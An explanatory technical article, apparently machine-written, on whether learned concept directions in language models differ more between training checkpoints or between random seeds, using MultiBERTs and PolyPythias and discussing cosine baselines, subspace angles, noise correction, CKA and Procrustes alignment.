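# Do learned concept directions vary more between training checkpoints or between random seeds?

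## What is being compared, and on which models?

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that researchers can use to detect or change a concept, such as positive sentiment. Each direction belongs to one particular set of weights, so it may change as training continues. A second model with the same architecture and training corpus but a different random seed, which here determines the initial weights and the order of the training data, may represent the same concept along a completely different direction. To find out which of the two changes is larger, and whether late directions are more reproducible than early ones, researchers need models that have been trained several times, with weights saved during training. Two public model families, MultiBERTs and PolyPythias, meet that need.

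### Activations and concept directions

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers in these vectors are called activations. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. In a model of width 768, each vector has 768 entries, so every token at every layer is represented by a point in 768-dimensional space.

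Sentiment is a convenient example because positive and negative texts are easy to collect. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023) wrote short film reviews from a template, with an adjective and a verb that were both positive or both negative, and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. They then used five methods to compute a direction from these vectors, including the two usual ones.

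The difference-of-means direction is the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones. With $P$ and $N$ for the two sets and $a_x$ for the activation on example $x$,

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_x - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_x .$$

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the same activations. In logistic regression, it assigns an example the probability $1/(1+\exp(-w \cdot a_x))$ of being positive, and training adjusts the weights $w$ to fit these probabilities to the labels. The direction is $w$ divided by its length. The two methods can give different directions because the difference of means doesn't depend on how the examples scatter around their averages, while the probe can give less weight to dimensions with large scatter.

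In the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, Tigges and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.991 between the probe direction and the difference of means, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The angle between them is under eight degrees. Other pairs of methods had cosine similarities as low as 0.726. Small angles can still matter in use. When the researchers classified the most extreme tokens in ordinary web text, the probe direction matched GPT-4's labels 89% of the time and the difference of means 80%. A comparison between models therefore has to use the same method for each model, or some of the measured difference will come from the method.

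Adding increasingly negative multiples of the direction to the residual stream also made the model's continuation of a glowing review steadily more negative. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. Removing the direction from the activations eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy in classifying sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of film reviews.

Many concepts have more than two values. A probe for parts of speech, for example, has one weight vector for each class, and together these vectors span a subspace instead of a single line. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) treats each probe as a matrix with one column per class and compares the subspaces that the columns span.

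### Seeds as rows, checkpoints as columns

Let $v(s,t)$ be the sentiment direction in the run with seed $s$ at training step $t$. A saved copy of the weights at one step is a checkpoint. The available directions then form a grid, of which this is a corner:

| | Step 20,000 | Step 200,000 | Step 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | v(0, 20k) | v(0, 200k) | v(0, 2M) |
| Seed 1 | v(1, 20k) | v(1, 200k) | v(1, 2M) |
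| Seed 2 | v(2, 20k) | v(2, 200k) | v(2, 2M) |

Comparing two entries in the same row measures within-run drift, the change in a direction between two checkpoints of one run. Between-seed distance is the difference between two entries in the same column, which come from different runs at the same step. If both the seed and the checkpoint differ, as with v(0, 20k) and v(1, 2M), the comparison mixes the two effects and can't show how much of the difference comes from each.

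Checkpoints have an order and a spacing, so how much a concept direction drifts depends on which two checkpoints are compared. Neighbouring checkpoints near the end of a run may barely differ, while the first and last may differ a great deal. Seeds have no such order, so seed 3 is no closer to seed 4 than to seed 20. A claim that directions vary more between seeds than between checkpoints therefore needs to specify which checkpoints were compared.

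Both quantities matter to anyone who wants to reuse a direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes an auditor who has trained a probe to detect harmful requests and wants to keep using it when a successor replaces the model. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two descendants of each, a reasoning model and a chat model. The probes remained usable, although on one test set they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Each descendant started from the base model's own weights, so this is a comparison between checkpoints from the same seed, extended past the end of pretraining.

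A probe can score lower when it is moved to a later checkpoint. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe frozen on a base model fell from a score of 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A probe refitted at every checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The experiment does not show whether the frozen probe's score fell because the direction had turned. The design of the probe matters too. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, rather than probes for a concept direction. One design, trained at step 400,000 of the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus, still scored 0.74 at the final step of 2,627,000, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another design, on the model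 OLMo3-7B, dropped from 0.67 to 0.56 when moved to later checkpoints.

Variation between seeds matters to an auditor when a developer retrains a model from scratch. It also matters to a researcher who publishes a steering vector from one run and hopes it will work in others. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tests this with a sentiment vector on several seeds of one small model. If directions change little between checkpoints but differ greatly between seeds, a probe will keep working as the same model trains further but fail on a retrained one, even if the two models behave similarly. The auditor would then need new labelled data after each retraining, but not at each checkpoint.

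### MultiBERTs

BERT is an encoder, a transformer that processes a whole passage at once and learns by filling in hidden words. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 reproductions of BERT-Base, the standard size, which has 12 layers and a width of 768. They did this because most published findings about BERT rested on a single set of weights, so nobody could tell whether a finding was due to the training procedure or to chance in one run. The release also includes the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method for drawing conclusions from several seeds. Each run lasted two million steps, with 256 sequences of text per step from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The seed changed both the initial weights and the shuffling of the data at once.

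All 25 models are available at the end of training, which gives 300 pairs of seeds to compare. Only five runs also have intermediate checkpoints. Each of the five has 28, saved every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 steps after that. This gives ten pairs of seeds at each intermediate step, and the pairs are not independent because each run appears in four of them.

The first of the 28 checkpoints is at step 20,000, one per cent of the way through training. Google's model card for seed 0, *MultiBERTs, Intermediate Checkpoint*, shows that the untrained weights at step 0 are also public, but the release has nothing between the two. Step 20,000 is too late a start for many concepts, because Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that performance on many of their linguistic tasks had already levelled off by then.

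*EarlyBERTs* fills the gap with new training runs from the five sets of step-0 weights. Müller-Eberstein lists 31 added checkpoints per seed, from step 10 to step 40,000. The original training corpus is not public, so the new runs used a similar but slightly different one. EarlyBERTs are therefore a second set of runs that overlaps with the first, and a direction from EarlyBERTs step 10,000 differs from one at MultiBERTs step 100,000 partly because the data differ. Comparisons within either set don't have this problem.

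### PolyPythias

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did for decoders what MultiBERTs had done for encoders. A decoder processes text from left to right and learns by predicting the next token, as the models behind present-day chatbots do. The starting point was Pythia, a suite of models that the non-profit research group EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, an English corpus of some 300 billion tokens. Pythia had one run per size. The new release added nine at each of five sizes, which makes ten seeds per size.

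Every run lasts 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints: the untrained weights, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on by doubling up to 512, then every thousandth step to the end. The grid is thus far denser than that of MultiBERTs, above all at the start, and each column has 45 pairs of seeds instead of ten. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, the model card for one of the runs, gives the dimensions and mentions a few extra runs in which only one source of randomness changes:

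| Size (parameters) | Layers | Width | Seeds | Extra runs, initial weights only | Extra runs, data order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 10 | none | none |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 10 | none | none |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 10 | none | none |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 10 | none | none |

The 160M models have the same depth and width as BERT-Base, so angles in both families are measured in spaces of equal dimension.

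A PolyPythias seed changes the contents of the training sequences as well as their order. The training software shuffles the documents and then packs them, which means joining them end to end and cutting the result into sequences of exactly 2,049 tokens. Because documents vary in length, their order affects where the cuts fall. If a long court opinion follows a news item under one seed and a recipe under another, it will be cut at different places, and its opening will share a sequence with different text. For this reason, van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order".

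The six extra runs at 160M make it possible to separate the effects of the two parts of the seed, initial weights and data order. According to the notes in EleutherAI's *PolyPythias*, the official collection of the models, three of these runs have new initial weights and the original 160M model's data order, and the other three have the original's initial weights and a new data order. Including the original, there are four runs, and so six pairs, for each factor. The public runs at the other four sizes don't separate the two factors. Pythia Paths, an unofficial guide to the releases, mistakenly says the same of the runs at 160M. MultiBERTs has no such runs, but comparing it with EarlyBERTs comes close, because the two happen to share initial weights and differ in data.

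In PolyPythias, the original 14M and 31M Pythia models serve as seed 0. Pythia Paths reports that, until late February 2026, their repositories held models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents, while seeds 1 to 9 used the standard version. EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* confirms the corpus for the 14M model. Published comparisons of seed 0 with the other seeds at these two sizes therefore vary the corpus as well as the seed, so it is safest to use only seeds 1 to 9. At 410M, seeds 3 and 4 had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Whether to include them depends on the question, because they are real outcomes of the training procedure, but two bad runs in ten can dominate an average.

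Only ten of the 154 checkpoints fall between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the models acquire most of their linguistic information. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) have published a 160M run, *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, with a checkpoint every 50 steps up to step 3,000 and every 200 steps from there to step 10,000. Because the run uses a single seed, it helps with comparing checkpoints but not seeds.

### What neither family can show

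The largest model in either family has 410 million parameters. van der Wal and colleagues say they chose more seeds and checkpoints over larger models because of the cost of computing. Within their range of sizes, which spans a factor of about thirty, small models were a good guide to how training proceeds in larger ones. But the largest model that Tsatsos tested is nearly eighty times the size of their largest. There is a suite of ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, built on the Llama 2 architecture, but its makers had not released the checkpoints when the PolyPythias paper appeared. Neither family includes different seeds of a model as large as current large models, so any statement about between-seed distance at that scale is an extrapolation.

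Model size also limits which concepts one can study. Every PolyPythias model performed at chance on the harder question-answering tests, including the Challenge portion of the science benchmark ARC. Such models can learn sentiment and parts of speech, but they may have no usable directions for deception or harmful intent, which an auditor would care about more. None of the runs included instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so the grid doesn't cover the drift that occurs when a developer turns a base model into a product.

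The two families also differ in architecture, training task and corpus, so we couldn't attribute a difference in their results to any one of these factors. Similar results would be some evidence that the finding doesn't depend on them.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that the field has no settled principles for deciding how far a finding about one model extends to others. It treats seeds of one architecture trained on the same data as the simplest population to start with. At four of the PolyPythias sizes, Trott compared seeds by following attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that attend to the previous token. The heads emerged at nearly the same point in training in every seed, around step 1,000, but their positions in the network were much less consistent. Two runs can evidently develop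 the same kind of head at the same time but in different places, and a concept direction also describes where a network represents something.

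## How is the distance between two directions measured, and what would chance give?

Tigges and colleagues compared two methods on one model by cosine similarity, and the same measure can compare two checkpoints or two seeds. For directions $u$ and $v$ separated by an angle $\theta$,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The vectors' lengths cancel, so the cosine depends only on their directions. Its sign matters too, since a vector with cosine −1 to a sentiment direction would rank reviews in reverse order.

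A cosine of 0.15 is evidence that two directions are related only if unrelated directions would rarely have a cosine that large. Suppose $u$ is fixed and $v$ is drawn at random, with all directions equally likely. If we choose axes so that $u$ lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so its mean is 0. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. Since the mean is 0, the standard deviation of the cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

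The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036 at width 768, the width of BERT-Base. About 95% of random pairs at that width have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07, or an angle between 86 and 94 degrees. The standard deviation is 0.088 at width 128, the smallest in PolyPythias, and 0.031 at width 1,024, the largest. A cosine of 0.15 is therefore less than two standard deviations from zero in the smallest models and almost five in the largest.

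For two checkpoints of one run, this baseline is probably too low. Activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, and any direction computed from them tends to point along the high-variance dimensions, even if the labels are nonsense. The two checkpoints may well share these dimensions. If 20 shared dimensions carried all the variance in equal amounts, two difference-of-means directions computed from randomly shuffled labels would have cosines with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22. Shuffling the labels separately for each model, recomputing both directions and repeating this many times gives a safer baseline.

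### Angles between subspaces

To compare the subspaces of two multi-class probes, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compute subspace angles in four steps. They replace the columns of each probe matrix with perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace, which gives $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. They multiply these to get $Q_A^\top Q_B$, take the singular values of the product, and convert each singular value to an angle with the arccosine. (A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ has non-negative entries, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.)

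Suppose that a model has only three dimensions. Probe A has columns (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and probe B has columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 4). The second column of A contains a copy of the first, and subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0). In B, the second column only needs dividing by its length, which gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

$$Q_A^\top Q_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 1 and 0.6 and angles of 0 and 53 degrees. The two planes share one line and open at 53 degrees around it. Comparing the second columns directly would have given 65 degrees, but that figure changes whenever someone adds a multiple of one column to another, even though the plane stays the same.

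*The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) explains principal angles geometrically. The first angle is the smallest between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already used. The paper also warns against relying on a single summary distance, because the error rate in its classification problem depended on the individual angles.

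The chance level for subspaces follows from the one for vectors. Let the subspaces have dimensions $p$ and $q$, with $p \le q$. The squared singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$ sum to the sum of its squared entries. There are $pq$ entries, and each is the cosine between two unit vectors. If the subspaces are unrelated, each squared cosine averages $1/d$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{p} \cos^2\theta_i\right] = \frac{pq}{d}.$$

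Spread over $p$ angles, this is an average squared cosine of $q/d$. For two probes with the same number of classes at width 768, chance gives:

| Classes in each probe | Sum of squared cosines | Root-mean-square cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 87° |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 83° |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 81° |
| 51 | 3.39 | 0.26 | 75° |

An angle of 80 degrees would therefore be a clear sign of overlap between two sentiment probes but not between two 51-class probes. The baseline also depends on the model's width. In a model of width 128, unrelated 51-class probes would be only 51 degrees apart. Angles for tasks with different numbers of classes, or for models of different widths, are comparable only relative to their own baselines.

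The way the angles are averaged also matters, because they vary widely. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) derives their distribution in the limit of high dimensions. For two random 51-dimensional subspaces at width 768, the angles in this limit range from about 60 to 90 degrees, with a mean of about 77. A researcher who reported only the smallest angle would get about 60 degrees even for unrelated probes.

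*Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) uses another baseline. Its cutoff for a meaningful angle is a low percentile of the angles between one fixed subspace and many random vectors. For a 51-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space, the fifth percentile is about 73 degrees. This cutoff is too loose for individual angles between large subspaces, because each angle comes from the best-matching pair of vectors. Roughly three in ten of the angles between random 51-dimensional subspaces would pass. But the paper counts a whole subspace as reproducible only if most of its angles pass, and random subspaces would still fail that test.

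Probes for several classes are usually softmax classifiers, which turn one score per class into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every column of the weight matrix changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so with $c$ classes the data determine only $c-1$ of the $c$ dimensions. For a two-class sentiment probe, half of the subspace may reflect the starting weights or the penalty the researcher chose. Subtracting one column from the other gives a single vector per probe, and comparing these vectors avoids the problem.

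### Separating change from estimation noise

Researchers estimate a direction from a finite set of examples, so two estimates from the same model differ even though the model hasn't changed. Write an estimate as $\hat v = v + e$, where $v$ is the direction that unlimited examples would give and $e$ is an error that averages to zero. In a high-dimensional space, independent errors spread over many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to $v$ and to each other. They add length to the estimates but almost nothing to their dot product. Two independent estimates of the same direction therefore agree with cosine

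$$\rho \approx \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + \|e\|^2}.$$

The same reasoning for directions from two models, with agreements $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, gives

$$\cos(\hat v_1, \hat v_2) \approx \cos(v_1, v_2)\,\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}.$$

If the true cosine is 0.9 and $\rho$ is 0.8 for both models, the measured cosine is about 0.72, so a true angle of 26 degrees appears to be 44. Two identical directions would appear to be 37 degrees apart. Dividing the measured cosine by $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$ corrects for this. Charles Spearman published this formula for correlations in 1904, as Moss (2019) recounts in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*. It also applies to cosines between directions because a correlation is itself a cosine between two centred lists of numbers.

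Using more examples reduces the noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied directions that separate examples of a concept from $N$ randomly chosen ones. They proved that the variance of the direction falls roughly as $1/N$ for penalised logistic regression, with similar results for the difference of means, and confirmed the rate on images, text and tables. Their theorem holds the concept examples fixed and redraws only the random ones, so it does not account for noise from the choice of concept examples.

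To estimate $\rho$, split the labelled examples into two halves with the same mix of classes, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine $r$ between them. Each half has only half the data and so twice the noise variance, which makes $r$ too low for the full set. Halving the noise term in the formula for $\rho$ gives the Spearman–Brown correction,

$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

A split-half cosine of 0.67 thus corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.8. The value from any single split depends partly on chance, and *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the usual practice of averaging the corrected value over many splits. Without the correction, the estimated cosine can exceed 1, the maximum possible value. In the example above, dividing 0.72 by 0.67 instead of 0.8 gives 1.08. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) uses uncorrected half-sample values,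 so it presents its adjusted correlations as a diagnostic instead of a calibrated estimate.

All of this assumes that the errors in the two directions are independent, which is doubtful when both come from the same texts. An odd film review shifts the sentiment direction in almost the same way at steps 100,000 and 110,000, because the activations have barely changed. The measured cosine is then too high, and dividing by $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$ raises it further. Between seeds whose axes don't correspond, the same review shifts the two estimates in unrelated directions. Using the same texts everywhere therefore makes within-run drift look smaller than it is without doing the same for between-seed distance, which biases the comparison towards finding that seeds matter more.

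Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, measured a similar effect in scores for how hard an image is to classify. The errors of two scores from the same training run had a correlation of 0.28, and in a simulation, a correlation of 0.3 between errors added 0.15 to the estimate. For concept directions, one remedy is to fit the first checkpoint's direction on one half of the texts and the second checkpoint's direction on the other half. The right divisor is then $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, without the Spearman–Brown step, because both directions come from half-sized samples.

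When the estimates are very noisy, no correction works well. Li and Ni applied Spearman's formula within each of the 100 classes of an image dataset and got correlations above 1 in magnitude in 70 of them. This happens because the formula divides by an estimate that may be close to zero. They proved that the expected squared error is infinite even when the numerator and denominator come from different seeds. They instead correct only if both reliabilities (the counterparts of $\rho$) are significantly above zero, and then divide by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. With 500 simulated examples, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 or fewer examples and a reliability of 0.2, the condition for correcting was not met in 84% to 94% of runs, so the method left the correlation unchanged.

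Early checkpoints are the most likely to fall into this range, because a model that has barely learned a concept gives a weak signal. If raw cosines between seeds rise during training, part of the rise may come from better estimates of the directions rather than closer agreement between the directions themselves. A study that compares early and late training should therefore report $\rho$ at every checkpoint.

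### The model's seed and the fitting seed

Some methods for finding directions involve random choices. The difference of means involves none once the examples are fixed, and logistic regression with a standard penalty has a single best solution, which training will reach from any seed if it runs long enough. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues use probes that learn a probability distribution over their weights. Fitting such a probe usually involves random sampling, so it has its own seed, separate from the model's.

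The distinction matters most for sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) fitted 96 of them, each with 16,384 features, to the same layer of one fixed GPT-2 model, changing only the fitting seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary contained one with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. This threshold is well above chance, even though picking the best of thousands of candidates raises the chance level. In 768 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions would typically reach only about 0.14.

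On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. Since the model never changed, the fitting alone caused the missing 25%. Dictionaries from two PolyPythias seeds could therefore match on only 75% of features even if the two models had identical features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features lay in a lower-dimensional region than the stable ones, and that this region was much the same from one refit to the next, so the features weren't simply noise. Different seeds appear to have produced different axes within a shared subspace. Comparing individual vectors would then show a large difference between seeds, while measuring subspace angles would show a much smaller one.

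The effect of the fitting seed depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared between seeds for dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, refitted a dictionary of 15 features five times and matched 93.3% of them, with a mean cosine of 0.886. However, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of increasing size on two embedding models and found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000.

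The practical solution is to refit the direction on the same model before comparing different models. If each half of a split-half test also uses a new fitting seed, $\rho$ reflects variation from both the choice of examples and the randomness of the fit.

### Comparisons that need no shared axes

A raw cosine between directions from two models is meaningful only if each coordinate in one model corresponds to the same coordinate in the other. If models trained from two seeds learn the same representation but one is rotated, the raw cosine between their sentiment directions may be zero. Three kinds of comparison avoid this problem by running both models on the same inputs.

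The simplest method is to correlate the scores of two probes. Each probe gives every text a score, $w \cdot a_x$, and these scores can be compared even if the probes use different axes. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, developed a version of this for comparing image classifiers with the visual cortex of monkeys. They compute the correlation separately within each class. Suppose two sentiment probes each give positive and negative reviews average scores two standard deviations either side of the boundary, which makes them about 98% accurate. If the probes had nothing in common beyond getting the labels right, their scores would have a correlation of 0.8 pooled over both classes but zero within each class.

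The method ignores any part of a direction along which the chosen inputs don't vary. It can also find agreement between perpendicular directions. If two coordinates of a model's activations have a correlation of 0.9, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second will give scores with the same correlation, although the angle between the probes is 90 degrees. Qian and colleagues point out that identical representations can also produce poorly correlated scores, because a classifier fitted with many dimensions and few samples is unstable. They reduce each representation to 25 dimensions before fitting.

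Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole representations instead of single directions. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations on the same $n$ inputs, one row per input, with the mean of each column subtracted. Each model gives an $n \times n$ table of dot products between inputs, $XX^\top$ or $YY^\top$, which carries the same information as the distances between the inputs. Turning the axes leaves the table unchanged. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

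$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

CKA compares everything in the activations, so it can be close to 1 even when two models differ completely on a concept that accounts for 1% of the variance. Its chance level can also be well above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score for unrelated representations grows with the ratio of width to number of inputs. For random activations with equal variance in every dimension, the score is about $d/(n+d)$, where $d$ is the width and $n$ is the number of inputs. At width 768, this is 0.43 with 1,000 inputs and 0.07 with 10,000. Taking the best score over many pairs of layers raises the chance level further.

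To correct for chance, they shuffle the inputs of one model, so that the rows no longer correspond, and recompute the score a few hundred times. They subtract the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores from the real one and rescale the result so that a perfect match still scores 1. A prominent finding was that more capable language models have higher CKA with vision models, but calibration reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both models, a measure with a much lower chance level.

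Correcting CKA for noise also takes more care than correcting a cosine between two directions. According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), the Spearman–Brown formula holds for similarities like CKA if the noise is spread across directions in the same proportions as the signal. If the noise spreads into directions where the signal is weak, averaging more observations raises the similarity faster than the formula predicts.

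### The Procrustes rotation

The third option is to find the rotation that best matches the two sets of axes, and then take an ordinary cosine. With $X$ and $Y$ as above, the aim is to choose an orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises $\|XR - Y\|_F^2$. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so $\|XR\|_F = \|X\|_F$ and

$$\|XR - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X^\top Y),$$

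where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on $R$, so the task is to make that trace as large as possible. Take the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$ and substitute it:

$$\mathrm{tr}(R^\top U \Sigma V^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(Z\Sigma) = \sum_i z_{ii}\,\sigma_i, \qquad Z = V^\top R^\top U.$$

$Z$ is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is itself orthogonal, which means that none of its entries can exceed 1. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are never negative, so the sum is largest when every $z_{ii}$ is 1, that is, when $Z$ is the identity matrix. Solving for $R$ gives

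$$R = UV^\top.$$

Schönemann's *A generalized solution of the orthogonal procrustes problem* (1966) gives a general solution. The resulting matrix $R$ may include a reflection as well as a rotation. MathWorld gives a small change to the formula that excludes reflections, but there is no obvious reason to exclude them for activations. The comparison maps $v_1$ into the second model's axes as $R^\top v_1$ and takes its cosine with $v_2$. The models must have equal width, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes, so the method works within MultiBERTs or within one size of PolyPythias.

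Li and Ni showed how much the choice of axes can matter. They trained three copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 with different seeds and correlated each coordinate of one copy with the same coordinate of another. The average correlation was 0.003. After they fitted a Procrustes rotation on half of the test images, the correlation on the other half was 0.813. CKA, which needs no rotation, gave 0.852.

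The separate half was essential because a rotation at width 768 has 294,528 adjustable numbers, enough to produce a good deal of agreement by chance. *DiffATS* (2026) calculates how much for random, unrelated subspaces, and its result also applies to two unrelated models whose activations have been rescaled to equal variance in every direction. With four times as many inputs as dimensions, or 3,072 inputs at width 768, the best rotation removes about 44% of the squared distance between the two models' activations on the inputs used to fit it. On new inputs, it would remove essentially nothing. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) guards against this by fitting on 80% of its pairs, testing on the other 20%, and computing the means for centring from the fitting set alone. By contrast, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports all its alignment errors, including those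 for Pythia-160M, on the same data used to fit the alignments.

If the rotation is fitted on texts chosen for the concept, holding out examples does not make the comparison fair. For any two directions, some rotation carries one exactly onto the other. If the fitting set consists of strongly positive and strongly negative reviews, sentiment accounts for much of the variance, so the rotation will align the two sentiment directions almost by construction, and testing on new reviews of the same kind would not reveal this. It is fairer to fit the rotation on ordinary text and compute the concept directions from a separate labelled set. Even then, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is no longer a safe chance level, because a fitted rotation tends to match high-variance dimensions with each other. Refitting the rotation on shuffled pairs of inputs gives a better estimate of chance.

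A low cosine after alignment can be misleading too. Dimensions with large variance dominate the fit, so the rotation may be poor for a concept that accounts for little of the variance, even if both models represent it the same way. Even when the aligned cosine is high, an auditor who wants to use a probe on the other model would first have to run both models on the same texts, compute $R$ and apply it to the probe.

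## On MultiBERTs, which is larger: the change between checkpoints or the difference between seeds?

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2023) used the same probes to compare checkpoints and seeds, and found that the difference between seeds was larger. From step 1,000 onwards, neighbouring checkpoints of one run were typically between 5 and 45 degrees apart, depending on the stage of training. Two seeds at the same step were consistently more than 80 degrees apart. Earlier studies of language models during training had mostly tracked how well probes scored rather than comparing their directions. But the published angles within a run cover only neighbouring checkpoints, so we can't tell from them whether an early direction is any closer to the same run's final direction than to another seed's.

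### How the study worked

The nine tasks cover parts of speech, syntactic dependencies (the grammatical relation of each word to another), semantic tags, named entities, coreference (which words refer to the same thing), topic, sentiment, question answering, and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another). The researchers used 29 MultiBERTs models from each of five seeds, including the untrained one at step 0. They then retrained each seed from its original initial weights to add 29 EarlyBERTs checkpoints between steps 10 and 19,000. They trained one probe for each task on each of the resulting 290 models, for a total of 2,610 probes.

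Each probe reads all the layers at once. It takes a weighted average of the embedding layer and the 12 transformer layers, then multiplies it by a matrix with one column per class:

$$h' = \sum_{i=0}^{12}\alpha_i h_i, \qquad \text{scores} = \theta^\top h'.$$

Training adjusts both the layer weights $\alpha$ and the matrix $\theta$, whose columns span the task's subspace. Its objective is to minimise a codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels $y$ to someone who already has the inputs $x$:

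$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{x,y}\log_2 p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\gamma).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the labels once the receiver has the probe, which is small if the probe predicts them well. The second is the number of bits needed to send the probe itself. It grows as the learned distribution over weights, $\beta$, moves away from a fixed prior, $\gamma$, which gives higher probability to weights near zero.

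A short codelength is harder to achieve than a good score. On untrained models, the probes for parts of speech and coreference already had F1 scores above 60 out of 100 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). They had probably memorised each word's random but fixed vector. Memorising takes a complicated probe, which increases the second term of the codelength.

The choice of prior may also widen the gap between checkpoint variation and seed variation. Each of the 768 input dimensions has one scale factor shared by all the classes, so training can switch off whole dimensions and leave a probe that uses only a few of the model's axes. *Quantifying Linguistic Variation*, a doctoral thesis (Müller-Eberstein, 2024), recommends this prior because it makes probes from different checkpoints easier to compare. Two checkpoints of one run largely share their axes, so their probes will tend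 to use the same few. If the axes of two seeds don't correspond, the prior won't make their probes more alike in this way.

### The change between neighbouring checkpoints

The subspaces turned sharply around step 100 and then more slowly until about step 1,000. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the probes' scores improved fastest, the subspaces turned by about 45 degrees from each checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, they turned by only 5 to 20 degrees between checkpoints.

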